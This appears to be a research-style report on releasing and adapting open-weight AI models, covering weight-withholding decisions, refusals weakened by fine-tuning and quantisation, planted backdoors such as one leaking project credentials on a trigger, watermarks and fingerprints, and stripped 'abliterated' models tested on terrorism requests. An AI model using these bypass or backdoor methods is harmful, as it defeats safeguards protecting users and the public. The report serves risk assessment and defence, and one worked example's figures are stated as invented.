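Thinking Machines proposes a looser approach, in which the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports at each step and uses what it learns to decide on the next. The company says it plans to publish the conditions under which it would stop, but it has not yet done so. Meta, long a leading publisher of open weights, has an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, now in its second version. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still immature. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that when Meta published its most advanced models in 2025, it released no assessment of them against the framework it had then.

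### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.AI's tests, the model scored 84.5 per cent at finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both at developing working attacks.

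Selected security partners used GLM-5.3 first, in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and later published the 320-billion-parameter model's weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no restrictions on use. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI co-wrote its framework with Z.AI, so neither his remark nor the framework's use of GLM-5.3 as a good example is independent.

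The delay gave defenders a head start. Z.AI says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. But maintainers still have to write fixes and users have to install them, and for many systems two weeks is too short.

The delay also did not make the published model hard to misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that does not publish its weights. A hosted model can also have protections that a downloaded file cannot. The finding about GLM-5.3 matters less than it seems to, because people with the weights could have removed much stronger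 refusals too. Two weeks of work on the model's refusals could not settle the more important question of whether a model with these abilities should have become public at all.

Z.AI may not have fully planned for the model's cyber abilities. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training and says that cyber capability, which it calls "emergent", grew faster than expected as it scaled that training up. Axios reports, however, that Z.AI had the model practise cyber tasks specifically to improve at finding vulnerabilities. If so, Z.AI had a way to control these abilities before release and chose not to use it. It could have left out that practice, or kept the resulting version as a hosted service for defenders and published one without it. It is unclear whether a version without the practice would have been much less capable. Thinking Machines suspects that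 some dangerous abilities appear only if a developer trains for them, but presents this as a hypothesis.

### What publication adds

Developers often defend a release by citing its marginal risk, which is the harm they expect if they publish the model minus the harm they expect if they don't. Attackers can already do some harm with other models, so publishing one that is no more useful to them adds little, even if its abilities look alarming in isolation.

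Thinking Machines used this reasoning for Inkling. It ran its own tests and gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI to test for help with weapons and cyberattacks and Apollo Research to look for signs of scheming and sabotage. It also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and these gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models offered. The company says this result was necessary but not sufficient for release, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use, for instance because it handles images and sound. It has published its conclusions in more detail than its scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the comparison was.

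How much publishing a model's weights adds to what attackers can do depends on which models the developer compares it with. Tse and colleagues include closed models, but an attacker can use those only through filters and under the developer's monitoring. For an attacker who wants to avoid both, the relevant alternative is the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed. A developer that compares its model with an equally capable closed one will therefore understate what publication adds.

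How much it understates this depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), produced newer estimates in July 2026 by looking for the closed model that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, most resembled. AISI's estimate appears in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

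| Measured by | Ability | Closest closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

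In AISI's main example of a long attack, a model had to complete 32 steps on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried ten times. AISI considers this evidence weaker than the short tasks because it comes from fewer tests. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan over many steps. AISI puts the lag of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 4 to 7 months. But on the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not itself at the frontier, so the range fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, better. Even for GLM-5.2, the range may slightly overstate the lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

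AISI found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber capability through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI did not test biology here, so these estimates do not apply to it. They also do not predict how soon open-weight models will match a sudden advance, as AISI noted about the jump made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, released less than five months later, has a similar ability to build complete attacks without human help.

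The lag helps show what a developer gains by withholding weights. If another developer will publish an equally capable model in five months, withholding this one prevents at most about five months of the extra harm. Defenders can use that time to find vulnerabilities. With early access to Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 in critical software, by Anthropic's count. A developer that withholds weights without giving defenders access to the model loses much of the benefit of the delay.

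The comparison also changes quickly. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI then found that Kimi K3 outperformed it, and by mid-September CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first. A model that would have raised the risk in June might not have raised it three months later.

Comparing models against a moving baseline also lets small increments add up over successive releases. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend, but their scheme has a related weakness. It prescribes less testing for models well below the closed frontier, so as the frontier rises, a model with the same dangerous abilities gets tested less.

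A simple remedy is to compare every new model with the best models available on a fixed date, so that the increments cannot accumulate. But as the baseline ages, this rule eventually forbids models that would add nothing to what attackers already have. Developers could then agree to a new date, but they would have to defend the change openly, which is better than letting the baseline drift with each release.

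### The case for openness

Deciding who gets the weights means considering the benefits of access as well as the harms. Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside, and much of what they know about weak safeguards comes from open-weight models. They could not have found the single internal direction behind refusals through a service that returns only text. Access to the protected weights also let outside teams disprove some developers' claims about tamper resistance.

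Defenders benefit as well. They can adapt an open-weight model to their own systems and use it during an attack without permission from anyone, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Hospitals and companies can process confidential records on their own machines. AISI also counts dependability as a benefit, because a model they hold will not change or disappear when its developer makes a new one. Open-weight models may also be cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of the Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

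The case for open weights is also political. If only a few companies hold capable models, they decide which languages the models handle well, which uses are acceptable and who can afford them. Open weights let a university in a poorer country adapt a model to a language that a large company would ignore. They also make it harder for any one company or government to control the technology. These benefits are hard to put a value on. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and had to infer them from estimates for open-source software and open science.

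Those who favour caution reply that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can never withdraw published ones. This is a strong reason to wait while an important test is unfinished. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because defenders and researchers lose something in every month of delay and can't recover it later.

Some benefits of open weights do not require a free download, and recognising this narrows much of the disagreement. Vetted researchers can study the weights in a secure facility, and vetted defenders can use a hosted model with looser filters. Hugging Face might not have needed an open-weight model if the developer of a closed one had approved the company for such access before the attack. But a hospital that is not allowed to send its records elsewhere needs a copy on its own premises, and no hosted service can make users independent of the company that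 runs it. Vetting also favours organisations that the developer already knows. A middle option would therefore probably keep much of the benefit to research and defence but lose most of the privacy and independence.

Özcan and colleagues also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A cautious developer may then bear the commercial cost of withholding its weights while attackers use its competitor's. This limits what a developer can achieve alone, but releasing its own model would still add to the harm unless the competitor's model is at least as useful to attackers.

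### A decision for the example model

The developer of the example model has two versions to consider. The unfiltered version failed the biology test by a wide margin after tampering, so its weights should stay private. The filtered version passed when it had only the knowledge in its weights, but failed when its prompt included scientific papers, which the lone microbiologist can find. The tests for cyberattacks and for the travel company's fine-tuning have not been done yet.

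The filtered version belongs in the yellow zone. The developer should host it with filters and monitoring, and let vetted auditors work with the weights on guarded machines. It can offer hosted fine-tuning if it adds examples of refusals to the customers' data, tests each altered model and keeps the weights. The travel company would then get the product it wants, and the developer could see whether the model's refusals had weakened. The developer should not publish the weights yet.

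The result of the trial already suggested could do the most to change this decision. The trial would compare people with the microbiologist's training who use only the papers with similar people who also use the filtered model without its refusals. Both groups would work on harmless planning problems that require the same skills. Suppose the developer decides beforehand to accept an improvement of at most five percentage points. With 60 people per group, one problem per person and about half of them succeeding, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points either way, far too wide to tell whether the improvement is within that limit. Reducing the margin to five points would take nearly 770 people per group. Giving each person many problems would lower that number considerably, but the trial would still be a larger undertaking than the tampering runs.

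The developer should also test the model's cyber capabilities with its refusals removed and with access to tools. It should set a fixed limit and compare the result with open-weight models available on a stated date, such as GLM-5.3 in September 2026. If the model exceeded GLM-5.3 by a clear margin, publishing the weights would give attackers new capabilities, and the developer should keep the weights private and continue hosting the model. If the model fell well short of GLM-5.3 on every part of the test, the cyber hazard would no longer be a good reason to withhold the weights.

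For biology, the developer should increase the number of tampering runs from five to 29 and include attacks that combine fine-tuning with supplied documents. A single credible run above 40 per cent without documents would rule out publication, whatever the results of the trial with people. If the developer found a serious misuse in the hosted service's logs that was not in the worksheet, that would also rule out publication, at least until it had tested the weights for that misuse.

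If a competitor published a model that was equally helpful with the same papers, withholding this one would be much less useful. The developer could then reasonably publish it after confirming that the two models were equal with their safeguards removed. It should give this as the reason, because the model would still have failed its own limit. The developer should also set a date, perhaps six months ahead, by which it will review the decision to withhold the model even if none of this has happened, because a temporary restriction could otherwise become permanent without anyone having argued for it.

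## Re-checking a model after fine-tuning, compression or re-hosting

If the developer of the example model later publishes the filtered version, the travel company might replace the hosted service with its own copy. It would fine-tune the copy on its customer correspondence, compress its weights to four bits each so that it fits on one chip, and put it on its website. Each step can change how the model behaves. The developer sees none of them, so only the travel company can check the result before the public uses it.

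### Management of change

In process safety, management of change is the rule that someone must review a change to a hazardous process before the process restarts. In 1974, staff at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that no qualified engineer had designed. The pipe burst two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. US rules for highly hazardous chemicals now require written procedures covering a change's technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. They exempt a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve with the same specification as the old one.

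The clearest like-for-like replacement for a model is an identical copy of its file, run on the same software with the same settings. Other changes should trigger a new check.

| Change | What it can alter |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Every weight, including those that produce refusals |
| Adding or removing an adapter | As much as fine-tuning; an adapter trained on the official weights may act differently on a compressed copy |
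| Merging | The refusals, which may match those of neither parent |
| Quantisation | Every weight, slightly |
| New system prompt | How the model interprets every request |
| New tools | What a bad answer can do, such as paying a refund |
| Document retrieval | What the model knows, and whose instructions it reads |
| New host or software | The precision of the weights, the hidden formatting around each message, the filters |

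A team that tracks only the model's weights will miss half of these changes. For example, if the travel company lets the model search customer reviews, anyone who writes a review can put text into the model's input.

### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with low-rank adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though less so than after training on harmful data. The 2023 experiments showed similar damage from ordinary instruction data in older models.

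The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model on harmless questions it wrongly refuses, paired with harmless answers, also makes it answer harmful requests. A company could easily create such a dataset by accident. If the travel company's model refuses questions about carrying knives or medicines in luggage, the obvious remedy is to collect those questions and train it to answer them.

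Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations, including a few unusual training examples and overly aggressive training settings. The paper argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns harmful requests into refusals. If so, the model may still recognise a harmful request, which would help explain why its safety can often be recovered.

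### Safety lost through compression

Companies often check only whether a compressed model still does its job. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that is enough, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of the 45 compressed builds, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Text quality in those ten, measured as similarity to reference answers, never fell by much more than two points and sometimes rose. The table gives seven of the ten builds. AWQ and GPTQ are four-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

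| Model | Compression | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (about two bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The size of the changes depends on how refusals are counted. When a language model graded the answers, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. One three-bit build is on the list because its refusals fell by 13.6 points, but by the grader's count no build in that format changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the study's ten-point threshold. The large losses appear with either method. Inspecting a model's internals could not replace testing its answers, because the internal direction behind refusals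 was almost unchanged in every build examined, including those that had stopped refusing.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller effects in both directions. Given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, a four-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, against 18.0 per cent for the original. A four-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 per cent, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The four-bit Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and neither did any eight-bit build.

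To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random ones of equal size. The average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors tended to reverse their effect. The result therefore depends on exactly how a particular program rounded a particular model's weights. Kaya also added only half of the real error to Llama's weights. This barely affected how well the model predicted text, but reduced how often it complied by 5.8 points.

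The two studies got opposite results even for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's GPTQ build refused much less than the original, while Kaya's complied slightly less, though the studies used different prompts and made their builds separately. Both cover only small models, and Kaya labelled the human-graded answers himself, so neither is enough to predict what would happen to the example model. Together they are a good reason to test the exact file that the public will use.

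Compression can also undo unlearning. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment in which compressed models recovered up to 83 per cent of the sensitive information that unlearning had suppressed.

### Repairs and their cost

Hossain and colleagues point out that repairs made during or after fine-tuning work only for someone who controls the fine-tuning, as the travel company does with its own copy.

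The simplest repair is to mix safety examples into the training data. In the 2023 experiments, this reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. If the travel company adds 1,000 examples of 300 tokens each to its 10 million tokens of correspondence, training takes 3 per cent longer and chip rent rises by less than 50 cents. The labour costs more, because writing and checking the examples takes about 83 hours at five minutes each. Half of the examples should be harmless questions that sound alarming, with proper answers, or the model may learn to refuse too much.

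*RefusalGuard* instead constrains fine-tuning to preserve the internal structure behind refusals. It reports much better safety after training on the mathematics problems and competitive performance on the task, but these are the designers' own results.

The easiest repair for damage from compression is to compress less, though this takes more memory. With the overheads Kaya reports, an eight-bit version of the example model needs about 106 gigabytes, nearly twice the 56 needed for a four-bit version. *Q-resafe* (2025) instead patches a model's safety after compression. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, which proposes a rival method, argues that the patch needs additional curated data and works with only some kinds of compression.

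### The order of work

A company that adapts a model can work through six steps:

1. Confirm where the file came from and that nobody has altered it.
2. Record every change since then.
3. Test safety and task performance against the original.
4. Rebuild the service controls that the developer's service used to supply.
5. Monitor the model in use.
6. Keep a version to return to.

The order follows guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 for organisations that run open-weight models themselves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes the guidance, which advises them to "establish provenance before behavior" and sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types.

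### What the file is

A program can reduce a file of any size to a short string of characters called a digest. Changing a single weight gives a completely different digest. To sign a model, the developer computes its digest and signs it with a private key. The travel company computes the digest of its download and checks it against the signature with the developer's public key. An unsigned digest on the download page gives weaker protection, because anyone who takes over the page can replace both the file and the digest.

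Testing a model's answers can't replace this check. The guidance says, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Two different files can give the same answers to every test question and still differ on questions outside the test.

Attackers can exploit this gap by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger they chose. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. The security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and one rented chip. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared in its input, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted another backdoor by changing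 about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters, in a memory component that some newer models have.

Checking the developer's signature would reveal either change if someone had made it after the developer signed the file. But a developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the backdoored model too, and the signature does not protect against poisoned examples in the travel company's own correspondence. An attacker can also design a model to behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, so the company should compress the signed original itself and avoid four-bit copies from strangers. Since no test can rule out a backdoor, the company should also keep passwords and payment systems out of the model's reach wherever possible.

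If a model has no signature, the guidance recommends recording its integrity as an open risk. Developers have also often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Researchers at F5 Labs warn against treating a download site's scan as a guarantee that a file is safe.

A customer of another company's hosting service never receives the model file, so it can't compute a digest. It can ask the host to state the digest, precision and system prompt in the contract, and it can compare the hosted model's replies with those of a verified copy. Different wording is weak evidence that the hosted model complies more or less often than the original. In Kaya's experiments, eight-bit builds reproduced only 7 to 35 per cent of the original's replies exactly but complied about as often.

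Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its digest, so the developer's signature no longer covers the result. The travel company should sign each of its own builds and record the parent file's digest, the training data, the programs and settings, the system prompt, the tools and the document sources. With that record, someone else could rebuild the model or find out which change caused a fault.

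### Testing against the original

The company should give both versions the same prompts and check whether the changes favour one direction, because some answers change for no important reason. In Kaya's eight-bit builds, the grade changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts while the overall rate hardly moved. On 400 jailbreak prompts, four-bit Llama-3.2-3B stopped complying with 54 that the original had answered and began complying with 13 that the original had refused. A split this uneven would very rarely arise by chance. Running an eight-bit build through the same test shows how much change to expect from a harmless modification.

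A person should read some of the answers. Kaya's automated grader marked 21 per cent of one model's replies as harmful, whereas Kaya himself marked 38 per cent, largely because he and the grader treated replies that broke off midway differently.

The test also needs legitimate requests, or a model that refuses everything will pass. Public tools can help a company without its own testers. In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free suite of tests and repair tools built with Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The suite uses the same list of risks as the guidance, but the travel company would still have to write the questions about its own bookings and refunds.

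A perfect score can easily be over-read. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it passes 300 independent ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so no failures in 300 prompts still leaves room for a failure rate of about 1 per cent. If visitors ask the chatbot 50 dangerous questions a day, that is one harmful answer every two days. The prompts must also be independent. Thirty questions in ten wordings each may tell the company little more than 30 prompts would, in which case the failure rate could be nearly 10 per cent.

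### A failed check and a retest

The travel company requires the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of harmful prompts. To allow for chance, it passes a build only if the model answers at most 16 of 500. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95 per cent would pass well under one time in twenty.

The official weights refuse 98 per cent of the prompts. After fine-tuning and four-bit compression, the rate is 81 per cent, with a margin of error of

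1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 500) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points either way. Even the top of that range is more than ten points below the limit, so the company can't blame bad luck. Bookings and refunds still work perfectly, and a test of those alone would have approved the model.

The company keeps the new build off its website and leaves the previous version running. Its record lists two changes, fine-tuning and compression, so it also tests the fine-tuned model before compression and finds that both did damage. It then goes back to the official weights and repeats the fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and the 1,000 safety examples. It retests the model on 500 new prompts that do not overlap with those examples, since the model might otherwise pass because it had already seen the questions. All these results are invented.

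| Build | Harmful prompts refused, of 500 | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First test* | | | |
| Official weights | 490 | 98.0% | Passes |
| Fine-tuned, 16 bits | 441 | 88.2% | Fails |
| Fine-tuned, 4 bits | 405 | 81.0% | Fails |
| *Retest on new prompts* | | | |
| Official weights | 489 | 97.8% | Passes |
| Repaired, 16 bits | 487 | 97.4% | Passes |
| Repaired, 4 bits | 469 | 93.8% | Fails |
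| Repaired, 8 bits | 486 | 97.2% | Passes |

The company chooses the eight-bit build and pays for the extra memory. This build refuses 12 of 500 legitimate travel questions, compared with 10 for the official weights, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It handles refunds as well as before.

It could have tried other four-bit methods until one passed, but each extra attempt raises the chance that a build passes by luck. If a build with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent has a 3.5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five such builds passes is about 16 per cent. A company that tries several builds should retest the one it chooses on prompts it has never used.

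### Putting the model into service

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend replacing the developer's missing service controls with input filters, output checks, access restrictions, request limits and human oversight, partly because a company can update these faster than it can retrain a model. The travel company can use a stricter filter than a general-purpose developer could. Its customers don't need help with chemistry, so it can block almost everything unrelated to travel. It can also require an employee to approve any refund above a certain amount, which limits the damage from a jailbreak, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake.

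Once the model is running, the guidance advises watching for new variants of the model, changes at the sites that distribute it, new methods of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. The company should assess these reports promptly because attackers read them too. It should also repeat its own tests on a schedule, in case somebody has changed a prompt or a tool without recording the change.

The company has to keep a complete version to return to: the weights, any adapter, the system prompt, the tools, the filter settings and the test results for that combination. Old weights with a new system prompt are another untested combination. The company should practise switching back before it needs to. Going back undoes the company's own mistakes but not a fault in the official weights. For that case, the company needs a way to turn the chatbot off and have its staff answer customers.

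## Tracing and limiting modified copies, and controls outside the model

If the travel company finds a fault in the official weights, it can switch off its chatbot and tell the developer. The developer then has to reach everyone else who holds a copy. A food producer would order a recall. EU food law requires businesses to know which other businesses they supplied, so a dairy can contact every shop that received a bad lot and tell the public which lot number to look for. The developer of an open-weight model has no list of who holds copies, because people can download the file without identifying themselves or get it from someone else.

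The developer can take down its own download page, ask other sites to do the same, and publish a corrected version. It can also publish the digest of the faulty file, so that holders can check whether they have it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing a model this way can make it much harder to find. Existing copies keep working, however, and even if the travel company were willing to switch, it would have to repeat its fine-tuning, compression and tests on the corrected weights.

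An incomplete recall is also much less effective for a model than for milk. If a dairy recovers 99 per cent of 10,000 bad cartons, the remaining 100 can harm only the people who drink them. But any of the 100 people who still have a dangerous model after 99 per cent of its 10,000 holders delete it can upload it again. Announcing the recall might even help attackers identify which version to keep.

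A correction can therefore limit accidents but not deliberate misuse. Against misuse, the developer can at best try to trace the model's output and modified copies.

### Watermarks in the model's text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that a detector can find with a secret key. In one common design, before choosing each new token, the program uses the key and the previous token to select a quarter of the vocabulary. It then raises the scores of the selected tokens, typically multiplying their odds relative to the other tokens by about 7.4. Readers notice little, but someone with the key can repeat the selections and count how many tokens come from the selected quarters.

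If a text has *n* tokens and *g* of them come from those quarters, the detector calculates

z = (*g* − *n*/4) / √(3*n*/16)

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 50 would match. With 80 matches, z is 4.9, and the odds of that happening by chance are well under one in 100,000.

On a hosted service, the developer's program makes these selections. Someone who runs the weights can leave that step out, so the developer of an open-weight model has to put the pattern into the weights. One way is to fine-tune the model to imitate watermarked text. Another method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights and later tests whether a text fits those numbers.

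In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested how well such watermarks survive modifications to Llama 2 7B. They generated 100 texts of 200 tokens after each modification and set the detector to wrongly flag 5 per cent of unwatermarked text. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that the detector recognised.

| Modification | Trained to imitate watermarked text | GaussMark |
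|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Four-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 99% | 96% |
| Half the weights deleted (the Wanda method) | 100% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 75% | 69% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

Compression hardly affected the watermarks, probably because compression methods are designed to keep the model's output the same. Fine-tuning on web text did the most damage. Fine-tuning on mathematics seemed to do less because the researchers measured detection on general text; the watermark had faded much more in mathematical text. Likewise, the travel company's chatbot might lose its watermark in messages about travel, which make up nearly all of its output, and keep it in everything else.

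More training on watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. In a much smaller model, GPT-2, the researchers compared training on 9 billion tokens with the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection was 84 per cent with the longer training and 73 per cent with the shorter. After the same number of steps on mathematics, it was 91 and 66 per cent. Nobody knows whether this would hold in a frontier model, and testing it would be expensive. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a method that better preserves a watermark when people merge fine-tuned versions of a model, without reducing performance before merging. That would be useful with ordinary holders, who aren't trying to remove the watermark.

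A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also too high for searching the internet. If 10 of 1,000 posts came from the example model and the detector caught all 10, it would also flag about 50 of the others. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the model's posts.

Watermarks are most relevant to text that people publish, such as propaganda or fake reviews. But Tse and colleagues warn that malicious users can strip the labels and produce large volumes of unmarked text. If the microbiologist in the hazard worksheet asks a private copy for advice, only he sees the answer, so nobody else can check it for a watermark. A detected watermark also identifies only the model that wrote a text, not the person who ran it.

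### Marks, fingerprints and ancestry

A developer that gives its model's weights to 50 approved organisations can make leaks traceable by adding a different secret pattern of tiny changes to each copy. If a copy appears online, the developer subtracts the original weights and checks which pattern remains. The changes from fine-tuning have no systematic relation to the pattern and largely average out over millions of weights, so in principle the developer can still tell who leaked the file. A leaker who knows about the marks can add random changes to hide them, or average two organisations' copies to weaken both patterns.

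That knowledge may deter an approved organisation from being careless, but it doesn't recover the leaked file. Marks are even less useful for a free download, because everyone receives the same file and the mark would identify only the model.

Fingerprinting can identify a model's descendants without adding anything to the model. Two models trained separately from random starting weights have essentially unrelated weights. The correlation between two unrelated lists of *n* numbers is typically about 1/√*n*, which is 0.0001 for a matrix of 100 million weights. The correlation between a model and its fine-tuned copy is usually close to 1, because fine-tuning shifts each weight only slightly. An ordinary fine-tune therefore leaves the evidence of descent almost intact, even when it destroys a watermark or the model's refusals.

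Someone can disguise a copied model by reordering its internal units, which changes the positions of the weights but not the output. More careful fingerprinting methods compare features that do not depend on the order. Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, in which a second model is trained on the first model's outputs, because the second model has its own weights. An outsider also cannot compare weights when a company offers the suspect model only through a service.

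High similarity also doesn't show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this question for models in the same family. The order matters because a licence's terms pass from the parent to its derivatives, so a company accused of copying might claim that its own model was the original.

Much of what public sites record about a model's ancestry comes from the uploader's description. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) tries to infer missing entries. Its method takes far less computing than comparing hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but it provides only weak evidence against someone who has deliberately mislabelled a file.

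With a reliable family tree of models, a hosting site could find the descendants of a faulty model and warn the people who uploaded them. It could also find copies that have been stripped of their safeguards but aren't labelled as such. Both uses would be limited to copies on its own site.

### Counting stripped models

Published counts of stripped models on Hugging Face differ widely because they measure different things. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a tool that removes refusals). The search for "abliterated" mentioned earlier found more than 8,000. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising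 models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

A repository is a page that holds one or more versions of a model. People often upload the same stripped model in several compressed sizes, so the number of distinct models is smaller than any of these figures. But a search by label misses copies that uploaders didn't label. The counts show that anyone who wants a stripped model can find one without any skill, though not how many people use the models or why.

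Stripped copies are also appearing sooner. According to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, the average time between a model's release and the first stripped copy online fell from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three. For one Alibaba model it was a day. If a developer finds a serious fault a week after release, someone has therefore probably already stripped the model.

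### Tech Against Terrorism's tests

Tech Against Terrorism also graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models in a pilot described in the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*. The testers sent each request once, with no jailbreak or follow-up, which is about the easiest test a model could face. Tech Against Terrorism reports that two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

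For the much larger second edition, from October 2026, the group tested 162 models and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Each model received 627 requests on subjects such as planning an attack, making weapons and radicalising others. ENTER.CO describes more than 200 requests in three rounds, which fits 209 requests each put in three ways: by someone openly claiming to be a terrorist, as part of a covert operation, and by someone claiming to be a safety researcher.

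Each model received a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on the most serious subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Of the 134 models, 81 failed. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that another 51 gave some useful advice, which left two provisional passes, both Anthropic models.

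The pass mark is strict. If 200 of the requests concerned mass-casualty subjects and a model gave a complete answer to one in 500 of these, it would fail about a third of the time (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how unsafe a typical model is, and the scores are more informative.

Removing models' safeguards through abliteration sharply lowered their scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 afterwards. All 13 models in the study whose safeguards had been removed failed. CBS News reports that open-weight models with their safeguards in place scored similarly to closed ones, while ENTER.CO says closed models did better on average. Either way, the difference was small compared with the effect of abliteration.

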